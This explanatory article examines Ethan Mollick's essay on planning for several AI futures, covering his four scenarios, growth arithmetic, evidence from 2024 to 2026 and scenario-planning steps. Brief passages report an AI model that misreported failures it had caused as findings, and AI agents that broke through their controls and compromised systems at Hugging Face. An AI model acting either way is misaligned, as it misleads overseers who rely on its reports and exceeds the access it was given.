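# Ethan Mollick's "Confronting Impossible Futures" and planning for rapidly improving AI

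## What the post argues and why organizations were not planning

In his July 2024 essay *Confronting Impossible Futures*, Ethan Mollick complained that organizations planning a decade or more ahead had made almost no allowance for the possibility that large language models (LLMs) would keep improving. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies use them to build chatbots, as well as AI agents that act with some independence toward a goal. The leading models that summer were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, published the essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, where he writes mostly about what people can do with LLMs.

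The sitemap for Mollick's newsletter lists the essay among the posts of 2024, but a repost on a site called MarketNews wrongly dates it October 2025. The date matters for judging the essay's forecasts.

### The argument in steps

Mollick writes conversationally and does not set out premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Many people inside the leading AI companies sincerely expect AI to keep improving until it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), some of them within about five years.
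2. Many other researchers, especially those independent of the companies, expect AGI much later or doubt that anyone knows how to get there.
3. Nobody can measure how far today's LLMs are from AGI, so nobody can settle the dispute.
4. Some of the predicted dates fall within the period that organizations already plan for.
5. Organizations already plan for other things they cannot predict, such as recessions, elections and natural disasters.

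Mollick concludes that organizations should plan for several AI futures instead of a single "official future", the one they assume in their plans, often without saying so. He names four possible futures, ranging from a plateau to AGI.

Mollick uses "AGI" to mean an AI that outperforms humans at every task, and admits the concept is vague. He refers readers to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor for the opposing view.

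The conclusion is modest enough that a planner who thinks AGI unlikely can accept it, just as a firm can have a recession plan without forecasting a recession. Step 5 is the weakest, though. A retailer planning for a recession can look up its sales in the last one, and an election has a known date and a short list of possible winners. Planners have no information like this about AGI, so the comparison gives them a good reason to have more than one plan but little help in deciding what to put in them.

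Mollick's second argument does not depend on forecasts of AI progress. In 2024 few businesses had worked AI into their operations, and he expected adoption to bring years of disruption even if the technology never advanced again. He pointed to effects on jobs, mass phishing campaigns and changes in how students learn. This is probably the better of the two arguments, because it also applies to readers who think the AI companies' forecasts are wrong.

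### What the forecasts measured

Mollick cites a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which the "average date" for AGI was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. He also cites prediction markets, where people bet on future events, which pointed to 2033. The 2047 date was 23 years away in July 2024, well outside a ten-year plan, so step 4 depends on the 10% chance, the prediction markets and the statements of company insiders.

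For the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI by name, and defined it as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". For each of the 1,714 people who answered this question, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to three estimates, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so the 2047 date is not quite an average of the respondents' own dates.

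Small changes in the survey's wording changed the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, and their answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for years the researchers had chosen, and their answers implied 34 years. A separate group of 774 was asked when machines could take over every occupation, as opposed to every task. Their combined forecast was 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast for all tasks, although the two events look nearly the same. The researchers could not explain the gap. The 50% date for all tasks had also moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, after moving only one year in the previous six. The survey can still be of use to a planner, but it is a poor basis for picking one date, which lends some support to Mollick's advice.

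By late 2026, parts of the survey looked out of date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that AI had made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Mathematics has many such tasks, since a computer can check a formal proof. This is a reason to distrust the survey's longest forecast for a single task, which was 27 years for AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award.

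The survey's other dates do not all deserve the same distrust. Survey respondents expected AI to take 19 years to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and progress on this task has been less dramatic. Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had flatly rejected papers produced by leading AI agents. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. With 2027 weeks away, machines do not yet do every task better and more cheaply than people, but this is consistent with a forecast that gave them a 10% chance of doing so. The 2047 date, however, reflects opinion from three years ago. Mollick told Sana Labs in 2026 that he had found the continued acceleration "a little surprising".

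### Three reasons for inaction

Mollick's explanations for why organizations were not planning are based on what he heard from people in industry, academia and government. He does not count how many companies had plans, so his explanations are best taken as the informed guesses of someone who talks to a lot of managers.

Mollick begins with superintelligence, meaning machines smarter than humans could comprehend. Believers expect such machines to save or doom everyone, and sceptics dismiss the whole subject as marketing. Neither view gives a manager anything practical to do. "Who can plan for a machine god?" Mollick asks, and if the only choices are to plan for that or for nothing, people choose nothing. He has kept to this view. In July 2025, on WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), he objected that public conversation dwelt on catastrophe and neglected how to make the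 technology work for people. In November 2026 he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should of course worry about the apocalypse, but that he had a thousand nearer worries. These included the damage to schools and the effects on jobs, and he wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. His focus has shifted a little, from why firms had no plans in 2024 to what governments and the press were neglecting by 2026.

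Poor documentation is the second reason. The AI companies had written guides for programmers but almost nothing for ordinary users, who relied on rumour and supposed magic phrases. Two of the most useful features were hard to find. Claude's artifacts, which let it build small working programs, were hidden in a preview menu, and ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run code, sometimes started only if the user told it to "use code". Many employees had used AI only through a cautious assistant in an office application, which could do much less than the best models. Mollick found that most people in his audiences had used only older systems such as GPT-3.5, and that very few had spent the ten or so hours he thinks it takes to understand a current one. A manager in that position underestimates what AI can already do and has no sense of how quickly it improved. It seems better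 manuals would not have solved the problem entirely, since Mollick told Mills that the chief executives he talks to still "don't know what to do with this technology".

The third reason is that when AI acquired an ability that once seemed to separate humans from machines, people mostly moved the line and carried on. Mollick's examples include creativity and the appearance of empathy. People could always find a new place to draw the line because AI is what he calls jagged, meaning it is strong at some tasks that people find hard and weak at some that they find easy.

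Mollick's main example is an automated entrepreneur. With one short prompt, he had Claude think of 20 ideas for an app for human resources professionals, choose the best, build a working prototype, interview him as a potential customer and make changes in response. When he shared this online, some people replied that a prototype is not a product, so Claude was nowhere near being an entrepreneur. Mollick agrees that a prototype is not a product, but he thinks the critics missed that Claude had done in seconds what takes his students months. The comparison favors Claude somewhat, since its only customer was Mollick playing a part, and students presumably have to find real ones. But the critics' mistake was more serious for anyone writing a ten-year plan, because they treated what a model could not do in July 2024 as a guide to what its successors would never do.

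Jagged failures still matter for planning. In the Sana Labs interview, Mollick treats them as evidence of where AI might fail and which work should stay with people.

### Moore's Law and the force of a shared target

Mollick argues that AI may well keep improving even if the companies are wrong about AGI. He draws on his first academic paper, which was about Moore's Law, the observation that the density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the 1960s. He found that the doubling came from many technologies rather than one. Everyone in the industry shared the goal of the next doubling, so many groups pursued it by different routes, and when one route failed, another usually worked. Gordon Moore's own early predictions relied partly on a technology called CCD that proved unsuitable, but outsiders never noticed because they saw only the trend line. The industry had made the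 expected doubling a target, and so the prediction became self-fulfilling. Mollick expects the pursuit of AGI to work in a similar way. The money going into AI pays for many designs at once, and users care only about what their AI tool can do.

This is a persuasive account of how progress can survive the failure of particular methods, and events soon gave it some support. In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their series *AI hype* that scaling, or training ever larger models on more data, would eventually run out, and that there was virtually no chance it alone could lead to AGI. In the autumn, three news organizations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. In December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor observed in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that many insiders had changed their views on scaling, including Ilya Sutskever, perhaps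 its best-known advocate. That same month, OpenAI announced o3, one of a newer kind of model that spends extra time working through a problem before answering. It scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier AI had scored above 2%. As with chips, progress continued through a new method when an older one ran into trouble.

However, Moore's Law is a single, hand-picked case. People remember it because the industry hit its target for decades, but investors and engineers in other fields have shared ambitious goals and got nowhere near them. Chipmakers also knew exactly what the next step was because they could count the components on a chip. AGI has no agreed definition, and Mollick concedes that nobody can measure the distance to it. A common goal and a great deal of money make continued improvement more likely, but they do not guarantee it and give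 little indication of how fast it will come, so planners still have to consider a plateau.

### Whether to believe the insiders

The first step of the argument relies on the beliefs of people in AI companies, who benefit from making bold predictions. In July 2024, Mollick's only response to this conflict of interest was that they seemed sincere. Sincere people are often wrong, so their sincerity is little help to a planner.

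He considered the objection seriously in a January 2025 post called "Prophecies of the Flood". Insiders, he wrote, are raising capital and lifting share prices, and may be persuading themselves of their own historical importance. Confident predictions about technology have also often been decades early. But he thought it unhelpful to dismiss the insiders' claims as hype, because public tests had begun to show what they were excited about. Besides its result in mathematics, o3 scored 87% on a set of graduate-level science questions. People with doctorates score 81% in their own specialty, with internet access. He also reported trying a Google research agent on startup funding, a subject he teaches. Within minutes it had read 173 websites and written a 17-page report. He spotted no obvious errors, but found the report a bit shallow and weak where the evidence conflicted.

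This is better evidence than sincerity, but it is not fully independent. The o3 scores came from OpenAI, and hardly anyone outside the company had used the model. Mollick adds in his notes that the science questions were publicly available, so o3 might have trained on them, and that it reached many of its correct answers to the harder mathematics problems through shortcuts rather than understanding. His trial of the research agent is more independent, since he ran it himself in a field he knows. He did not take a position on the companies' timelines. He was most concerned that society was not preparing even for the AI it already had.

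### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different difficulty, which would remain even if every insider were honest and correct. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that new methods, the products companies build from them, and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed, and that the economy changes only after adoption. Based on earlier technologies, they expect AI's large effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

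It also doesn't mean that AI will stop improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July 2026, "We're not AI skeptics." He argued that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI taking over AI research and beginning to improve itself. By November he, Kapoor and Bommasani were writing that they expected capabilities to keep rising quickly, while people and organizations set the pace of change in society. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, so the useful question is whether anyone can make the trials faster.

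Mollick accepts much of this. In "Prophecies of the Flood" he wrote that organizations change slowly, and that AGI could arrive without most people noticing. Slow change is a reason to plan early, since a firm may need years to retrain its staff or rebuild its systems. The forecasts he cites leave a gap, though, because the researchers in the 2023 survey were instructed to ignore adoption. A hospital or an insurer needs to know both what AI will be able to do and when its regulators, customers and staff will let it use those abilities.

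## The four futures and the growth each implies

Mollick gave the four futures only one sentence in his essay and referred readers to his book *Co-Intelligence*, published a few months earlier, for a description. The book's last chapter calls them "As Good as It Gets", "Slow Growth", "Exponential Growth" and "The Machine God". The chapter is short and speculative, but it is more useful to a planner than the labels alone.

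### Life in each future

In the plateau, AI never becomes much better than it was in early 2024. It takes over some tedious tasks, but it makes too many mistakes to replace most workers. Criminals and propagandists can still do a lot of damage, because AI could already fake pictures, voices and writing well enough to make people doubt what they see online. Governments can write rules for a technology that is no longer changing much, and people keep control of it.

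Under slow growth, models improve noticeably but manageably each year. Analytics Vidhya's review, *Co-intelligence*, gives Mollick's figure as 10 to 20% a year. AI does more of people's work each year, but workers and schools have time to adjust. Fraud also gets worse, but slowly enough for police and lawmakers to respond. Mollick also hopes AI could help scientists, who publish more than anyone can read. People remain in charge and can correct their mistakes as they go.

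Exponential growth brings the same changes too fast for institutions to keep up. Mollick describes a flywheel in which companies use AI to build better AI, and he suggests that models could become hundreds of times more capable within a decade. Criminals could use such models to break into almost any computer system or to help make dangerous pathogens. Governments would probably use AI to defend themselves, with some loss of privacy. There might be much less work, which could mean shorter working weeks or a need for some form of basic income. People still formally have control but little time to exercise it.

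In the AGI future, machines match human intelligence, then design still smarter machines, and human dominance ends. The machines might look after people or treat them as an obstacle. Mollick does not work out what jobs or policing would look like, and it is hard to see how he could, since people would no longer make the important decisions.

In the essay, Mollick did not rank the four futures and wrote only that all of them remained possible. Elsewhere, he thought slow and exponential growth the most likely, and he called the plateau the least likely, according to Analytics Vidhya. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reported that he also thought an existential threat unlikely and included it because there were "enough serious people worried about it". He wanted readers to concentrate on slow and exponential growth because people still have choices to make in those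 futures.

### The growth figures

Small differences in yearly growth become large differences in ability over a ten-year plan. If ability grows by a fraction *r* each year, after ten years it is (1 + *r*)^10 times its starting level.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0% | never | 1 times |
| Slow growth, low end | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
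| Slow growth, high end | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| Moore's Law | 41% | 2 years | 32 times |
| Exponential growth, low end | 58% | 18 months | 100 times |
| Doubling every nine months | 152% | 9 months | about 10,000 times |
| Doubling every five months | 428% | 5 months | about 17 million times |

The 100 in the table is a cautious reading of "hundreds of times". At 500 times, ability would double about every 13 months. The last two rows use Mollick's statement in later talks that AI ability doubles every five to nine months. He may have meant to describe recent progress rather than forecast the next ten years, but if that rate held for a decade, the total increase would be at least a hundred times the low end of the range in his book.

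These multiples have no unit. A company can say its sales doubled because it counts them in dollars, but there is no agreed way to measure AI ability, so the same progress can fall into different futures depending on the measure.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that places models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 127. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September 2026, scores 166, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Dividing one score by the other suggests growth of about 12% a year, well inside the range for slow growth.

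METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the leading models' limit by this measure had been doubling every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, faster than anything in the table.

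Neither calculation measures how much more capable AI has become. Epoch's index has no true zero, so dividing its scores makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. And a job that takes a person eight hours is not necessarily eight times as hard as one that takes an hour. The figures are useful only for the shape of growth in each future (flat, gentle or steep).

### Problems with the classification

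"Slow growth" would be a better name for the future Mollick calls "linear growth", because growth of 10 to 20% a year compounds, which makes it exponential at a low rate. Linear growth would add the same amount every year. If that amount were 10 to 20% of the starting level, AI would be only two to three times as capable after a decade.

The four futures also leave out growth between about six times and a hundred times. Moore's Law, Mollick's own example of sustained improvement, falls in this range at 32 times. A planner could reasonably consider this range the most likely.

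A more serious problem is that the four futures overlap, because the plateau, slow growth and exponential growth are rates of progress, whereas AGI is a level of capability. Exponential growth could lead to AGI within a few years, slow growth could reach it much later, and progress could stop soon after AGI arrives. Mollick partly acknowledges this when he says that linear or exponential growth is possible without AGI. The overlap means that nobody can sensibly give the four futures probabilities that add up to 100%, since two of them could come true in the same decade.

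The book and the essay define AGI differently. In the book, AGI is sentient and leads to superintelligence. In the essay, it only has to outperform people at every task, which a machine might do without being conscious or taking over. A firm cannot do much about the book's version, but it could plan for the essay's, for example by asking what it would sell if its customers could get expert work almost free.

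The four futures describe what AI can do, but not how quickly organizations adopt it. Exponential growth with slow adoption might feel to an insurer much like slow growth. Mollick has since made this gap between capability and adoption central to his writing. In *The Overhang* (2026), he said that AI was still on an exponential curve and that many of the worries about it mainly concerned how slowly human systems keep up. He did not revise the four futures to include adoption speed.

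### Progress from 2024 to 2026

Mollick has repeated one informal test often enough to give a sense of how AI has improved. In 2024, Claude built a prototype app and interviewed him about it. In November 2026, he asked a new Anthropic model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. As he recounts in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped before the business took anyone's money, so he never learned whether the model could run it, but the model had still done much more work than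 the 2024 app required.

He had described the shift behind this in March, in *The Shape of the Thing* (2026). Until late 2025, people mostly worked with AI by going back and forth with a chatbot. By March, they could hand an agent hours of work and get useful results in minutes. Big Medium noted that the essay included a small group of software firms whose agents wrote all the code, with no human review. Mollick also cited a 94% score on the graduate-level science questions on which o3 had scored 87% in December 2024. The agents are better evidence of growth, since test scores can't rise much once models are near 100%.

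Broader measures also show progress speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But one of the four measures of progress it compared did not speed up. This was a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and a straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggested that companies had not focused their recent training on this kind of work.

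The most dramatic figure comes from pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies measure it before training the model to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the 13 models in it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

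The earlier part of the record is a reason not to read this as slow growth turning into exponential growth, though it looks that way. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. A planner who watched only loss would have seen a near-plateau in 2024 and 2025 and badly underestimated progress.

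The recent drop may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the curve should flatten again. gw offered this as the default explanation, not a certainty, and it seems reasonable, particularly because broader capability measures did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another hypothesis for that mismatch, from METR researchers, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

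AI has lagged behind on work that calls for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment that gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. The round also produced some evidence of progress. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try,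 and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Mollick's exponential future depends on the flywheel, and there is now some evidence for one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

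In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have made the same improvement in training, a year or so apart. The difference matters for a ten-year plan because a one-off improvement raises the growth rate once, whereas a flywheel could keep raising it.

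### Which futures remain

The evidence rules out the plateau since 2024. It also rules out slow growth for coding and mathematics, if slow growth means the gradual change Mollick described rather than a percentage on an index. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Exponential growth best describes tasks that a computer can check. Slow growth may still be a fair description of some open-ended work.

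AGI has not arrived in the essay's sense. Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November, but he was using an easier definition, which only requires AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and, as he said, most actual jobs.

All four futures are still possible. New laws, a shortage of money or a technical obstacle could stop progress, but AI would now plateau at its late 2026 level, so a plan written in 2024 for a plateau is already out of date. Growth could slow if companies cannot extend their recent methods to work that computers cannot check. If the flywheel is real, growth could continue or accelerate, and AGI might follow. Planners therefore have less reason than in 2024 to treat AGI as a remote possibility.

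## How to test a strategy against the four futures

Mollick recommends scenario planning, which means testing a strategy against several possible futures instead of one forecast. Shell developed the method about 50 years ago, when its main unknown was the price of oil, according to IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023). An oil company cannot predict the price, but it can ask how its plans would do if oil were cheap and how they would do if it were expensive.

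The descriptions need not be forecasts. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues explain the version of scenario planning taught at Oxford, in which a good scenario is plausible rather than probable. It should make managers question their official future, which the paper calls the "ghost scenario". The paper follows two companies through the process, the Finnish food producer Fazer and the British employee-benefits insurer Unum Limited.

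### The steps in order

1. Name the decision and its horizon. "Our AI strategy" is too vague to test, but "whether to sign a five-year support contract" is not. Then write down what the current plan assumes. Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions they all shared, and had the management team pick the three or four that mattered most.
2. Choose the futures. These can be Mollick's four or another set. Unum kept its official future as one of its four scenarios, so that executives could compare the others with it.
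3. List the outside forces that could affect the decision. Planners often use the headings social, technological, economic, environmental and political, or STEEP. Fazer began by asking what would happen if its sales volume fell by a tenth or more, and found that such questions kept attention on the company itself. It got further by asking what might happen to the crops it buys.
4. Describe each future, including how it came about. The American Planning Association's *Dealing With Uncertainty?* suggests asking what the future looks like, what its risks and opportunities are, and what you can do today to prepare. At Unum, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and worked out a chain of events leading to a given outcome in 2040. The strategy itself only ran to 2030, but the later date encouraged people to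 think more broadly.
5. Test each option in each future, with numbers where possible.
6. Pick a robust choice, meaning an option that does acceptably in all the futures, even if it is the best in none.
7. Set indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that one future is becoming more likely than another. Decide now what the firm will do if they appear.

Unum started work on its scenarios in January 2025 and presented them to executives in March. A small firm could do a rough version of the exercise in an afternoon, though it would probably have to skip most of the research in step 3.

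### Mollick's shortcut

Mollick linked to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions for one purpose, instead of explaining these steps in his One Useful Thing essay. He wrote that he had taught scenario planning many times, and that it takes a long time to learn and even longer to carry out. He said that GPT-4o did a good job of "the heavy lifting".

The link probably led to *The Four Futures Planner*, a GPT whose instructions a third party has posted. The posted copy gives the maker's name as "None", so the connection is not certain, but its descriptions of the four futures match the book's. They also contain doubled words, such as "50 fifty years" and "6 six hours", which look like a copy editor's changes with the old and new words both left in. Few people besides Mollick and his publisher would have had the edited manuscript.

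Under the instructions, ChatGPT should ask which career or strategy the user wants to test, research the STEEP forces online, and use "the techniques developed at Shell". It should then produce a table and a two-by-two grid with a title, a short story and indicators for each future. The instructions leave out the official future, the options under consideration and a robust choice, so users have to bring these up.

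The two-by-two grid is a more awkward problem because it needs two uncertainties that can vary independently, such as the price of oil and the strictness of regulation. Mollick's four futures differ mostly in how fast AI improves, from no progress to AGI. ChatGPT must therefore either invent a second uncertainty or put the futures in boxes that don't fit them. The easiest fix is to drop the grid and list the futures instead. Someone who wants a grid can use the speed of AI progress as one axis and choose the other to suit the decision.

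### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm expects 1 million customer support cases a year for the next five years, and a supplier offers it two contracts. The fixed contract costs $5 a case, or $25 million in total. The flexible contract costs $5.50 for each case that people handle and $1 for each case that AI handles. These prices and the AI shares in the table are assumptions for illustration, and the shares are averages over the five years.

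| Future | Assumed AI share | Cost of flexible contract | Compared with fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | $26.4m | 5.5% more |
| Slow growth | 20% | $23.0m | 8% less |
| Exponential growth | 50% | $16.3m | 35% less |
| AGI | 80% | $9.5m | 62% less |

The flexible contract is the robust choice because it costs about $1.4 million more in the plateau but less in the other three futures. Even if AI never handled any cases, the firm would pay $27.5 million, so flexibility can cost it at most $2.5 million extra, as long as the number of cases stays the same.

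If AI handles a share *a* of the cases, the average case costs $5.50 − $4.50*a*, which equals $5 when *a* is about 11%. This break-even share is more useful than any figure in the table, because managers who disagree about whether AI will handle 20% or 50% of cases can still agree that it will handle more than 11%. A share that rose steadily from zero to 22% over the five years would average 11%, which is enough to break even.

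The AGI saving is the largest of the four but the least reliable. If AI outperformed people at every task, customers might have their own AI agents fix their problems, and the firm might not get a million cases a year. The $1 price would be unlikely to last, and the supplier and the firm's own product might not survive. The AGI saving also makes up more than half of the total across the four futures, so it would dominate an average. The decision does not depend on it, because the flexible contract is already cheaper under slow growth.

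The other assumptions are also worth testing. If one in five of the cases that AI handles came back to a person at $5.50 each, AI cases would cost an average of $2.10. The break-even share would rise to about 15%, and the saving under slow growth would fall from $2 million to $0.9 million. The flexible contract would still be the better choice, but with much less room for error.

The weakest assumption may be the 5% share in the plateau. AI could already do a great deal by late 2026, so a share that low would more likely mean the firm or its customers had been slow to accept AI than that AI could not do the work.

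### Choosing a different set of futures

A planner who thinks adoption matters more than ability can build adoption into the futures. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, wrote in 2026 that the most obvious axes for AI and jobs were how fast AI's abilities grow and how fast organizations adopt them. Crossing the two would separate a world of brilliant AI that few firms use from a world of mediocre AI that everyone uses. But he merged them into one axis, the size of AI's impact, because adoption seemed to him to be the limiting factor. His second axis was whether companies use AI mainly to cut costs or to do more.

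The merged axis suits the support contract well because the firm's bill depends only on how many cases AI actually handles. It would be less suitable for a company deciding whether to build its own AI tools, because it doesn't distinguish between two causes of a small impact. Organizations could be slow to adopt capable AI, or AI itself could have stopped improving, and the company probably has more to gain from its own tools if adoption is slow. His second axis is also less useful as an outside force because it is partly the firm's own choice.

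The four futures from Deloitte, the consulting firm, depend on whether AI projects improve companies' performance and whether the benefits are widely shared, not on how fast AI progresses. In "bubble bursts", AI's output looks better and better but still contains subtle errors, and firms that cut staff too early are left short of staff. This scenario is a good test for a manager who worries more about wasted investment than about superintelligence. But Deloitte's futures only run to the end of 2027, so they are of little use for a new five-year plan.

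The British government's set of scenarios is the most thorough. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials first built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, officials separated job displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. Two of the new scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", assume that AI progress slows, so both would fall under slow growth in Mollick's list. In "Slow Burn", few organizations adopt AI and there is little disruption, whereas in "Open Frontier" many adopt it and job losses are considerable.

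Economic scenarios may suit a bank or a retailer better, since its sales depend on other people's wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy up to 2030. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. A lender with many accountants among its borrowers would then be in a very different position from one that lends to electricians.

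Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Users can change the model's inputs, so they can test AI's ability (how many tasks it affects) separately from its adoption (how widely people use it). The model leaves out advances in robotics and any fall in consumer spending caused by job losses. Such a fall matters a lot to a retailer because it could make the extreme scenario much worse.

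A planner should also check how recent a set of scenarios is. On 24 November, Scott Snyder (2026), a senior fellow at Wharton, offered business leaders a new set in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*. He begins with the conflicting signals of the previous six months, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such security failures could slow adoption even while AI improves quickly, and a firm using Mollick's four futures would have to add them as an outside factor.

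No set of futures is best for every decision. To choose a call center contract, the support firm needs only a range of AI shares, which Mollick's list can supply. It doesn't need to study international cooperation on AI first.

### Indicators and the impossibility list

A good indicator is more likely to appear in one future than in another. Many published indicators fail this test. Deloitte lists signals for each of its futures, but declining trust appears under both "growth with costs" and "bubble bursts", so a manager who saw trust fall would not know which of the two to expect.

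A firm that relied on employment figures to identify which scenario was unfolding would find out late. AI's effects on the American labor market have been small so far, and Korinek and colleagues point out that this fits both modest change and the early stage of something extreme. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

Tests of AI's abilities can give earlier warning. Mollick, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do but definitely cannot do today. His example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Whenever a new model comes out, the firm tries the list again. Because the tasks come from the firm's own work, a change in the results is more relevant to its plans than a record score on a public mathematics test would be.

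That December, in another passage that Willison reproduced, Mollick turned the idea into a test of how seriously a firm takes AI. He asked whether the firm had people who immediately ran that week's new models from OpenAI and Google through its own benchmarks, and whether it changed any plans as a result. He wanted non-technical staff among the testers.

The support firm could keep a few hundred old cases with known good answers and give them to every new model. It should also track the share of live cases that AI handles. If the test score rises but the live share does not, the obstacle is probably adoption, and waiting for a better model won't help. The firm might decide in advance to review the contract if the live share is still below 11% after two years. O'Reilly uses a looser method, which he calls watching for "news from the future". He collects reports of layoffs, wages and new products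 and asks which future each supports. This is a sensible way to follow events, but without a threshold set in advance, people can easily read almost any news as support for what they already believe.

### How the exercise goes wrong

ChatGPT can produce four futures in a minute, but they may all rest on the same assumption. *Providing Certainty Is Not the Job* describes an informal trial in which a practitioner asked Claude about augmented reality in 2030 and then requested three alternative scenarios. Claude's scenarios covered widespread wearable devices, remote collaboration, and social life and entertainment, and all three assumed that the technology would catch on. One trial is weak evidence about LLMs in general, but planners can easily check for this fault by asking whether any of the scenarios would make the current strategy a mistake.

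Unum used AI more carefully. It asked an LLM for arguments for and against each assumption, with links to sources, and its staff then read the sources. Fazer had outside experts review what its LLM wrote.

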